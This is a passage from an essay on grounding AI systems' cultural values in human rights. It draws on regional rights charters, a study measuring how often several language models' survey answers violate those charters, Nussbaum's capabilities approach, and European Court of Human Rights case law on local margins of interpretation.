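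Schmer-Galunder's criticism counts more against value profiles than against rights, because a profile consists of the measured preferences she distrusts, while a right can protect a practice without assigning it a number. Rights doctrine also now covers groups as well as individuals. The African Charter recognizes rights of peoples, and *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that cultural rights and the right to development require equal opportunities to take part in developing and using AI. Respect for local culture is therefore part of the floor. Taking relationships seriously also explains why the 24-year-old may owe the parents help, but it doesn't show that the parents may use force.

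Prabhakaran and colleagues concede that Western states have used human rights for their own political purposes. But they reply that anti-colonial movements invoked these rights against foreign rule, and that people from the Global South helped build the institutions that enforce them. Later regional agreements support this reply in the case of consent to marriage. The Arab Charter on Human Rights, the African Union's protocol on women's rights and the human rights declaration of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) all require free and full consent. These documents make it difficult to describe consent as a purely Western idea, but they don't establish a popular consensus, because governments wrote them and some of those governments don't answer to their people.

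Zhou and colleagues report a tension between cultural variety and rights. They had five older models answer the World Values Survey, and three models judged whether each answer violated an article of the Declaration or of three regional charters. Their summary says that models with less Western values were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. The detailed results are less clear:

| Model | UN Declaration | ASEAN declaration | Arab Charter | African Charter |
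|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| Qwen | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| BLOOM | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

GPT-3.5 was the closest to Western countries overall and BLOOM was the farthest. BLOOM violated the UN Declaration more often than GPT-3.5 but violated each regional charter less often. Most of the gaps are also small for a method that misjudged about 9% of the answers people checked. GPT-4, which was nearly as Western as GPT-3.5, had the fewest violations under every document. These results give no good reason to think that a model must sound Western to respect rights.

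### Room for local interpretation

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposes a shared list that leaves room for local differences. It contains ten central capabilities, things that every person should be able to do or be, such as living in good health and planning one's own life. She words them in general terms so that each country's citizens, legislatures and courts can specify them. For example, Germany bans antisemitic speech that the United States protects, and she thinks both can be reasonable ways to specify free expression, given the two countries' histories. The list protects opportunities, which people are free not to use. Someone can let their family choose their spouse, for instance, as long as refusing was a real option.

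General wording makes agreement easier but lets a government describe almost anything as its own specification. The European Court of Human Rights handles a similar problem by giving national authorities a *margin of appreciation*, which is some room to decide how to apply a right, subject to the court's review. It allows no margin for torture. In *Handyside* (1976), the court upheld Britain's seizure of a schoolbook with a frank section on sex, reasoning that national authorities were better placed to judge what local morals required. In *Dudgeon* (1981), it ruled against a Northern Ireland law that made sex between men a crime, although many people there supported the law. The margin was narrower because the law reached into the most intimate part of private life.

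The same approach would work for the marriage case. A country could decide who may conduct a wedding and what part relatives play in arranging it, and its version of an assistant could follow those customs. But the country could not let a family's agreement replace the consent of the person getting married. The weights would then influence how the assistant discusses a match with someone who is free to refuse it.

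Review doesn't always protect minorities. In 2014 the Court accepted a French ban on face coverings in public, partly out of deference to France's view of how its citizens should live together, so a majority's customs prevailed over the religious practice of a small group of women. But the women could bring a case and read the judges' reasons, and users of an AI system usually can't do either. A company that lets a ministry interpret "coercion" for the local version of its AI system would need an outside body that can hear complaints from the people affected and overrule both the ministry and the company. Existing courts could do some of this in Europe, but Southeast Asia has no regional court to enforce its human rights declaration.
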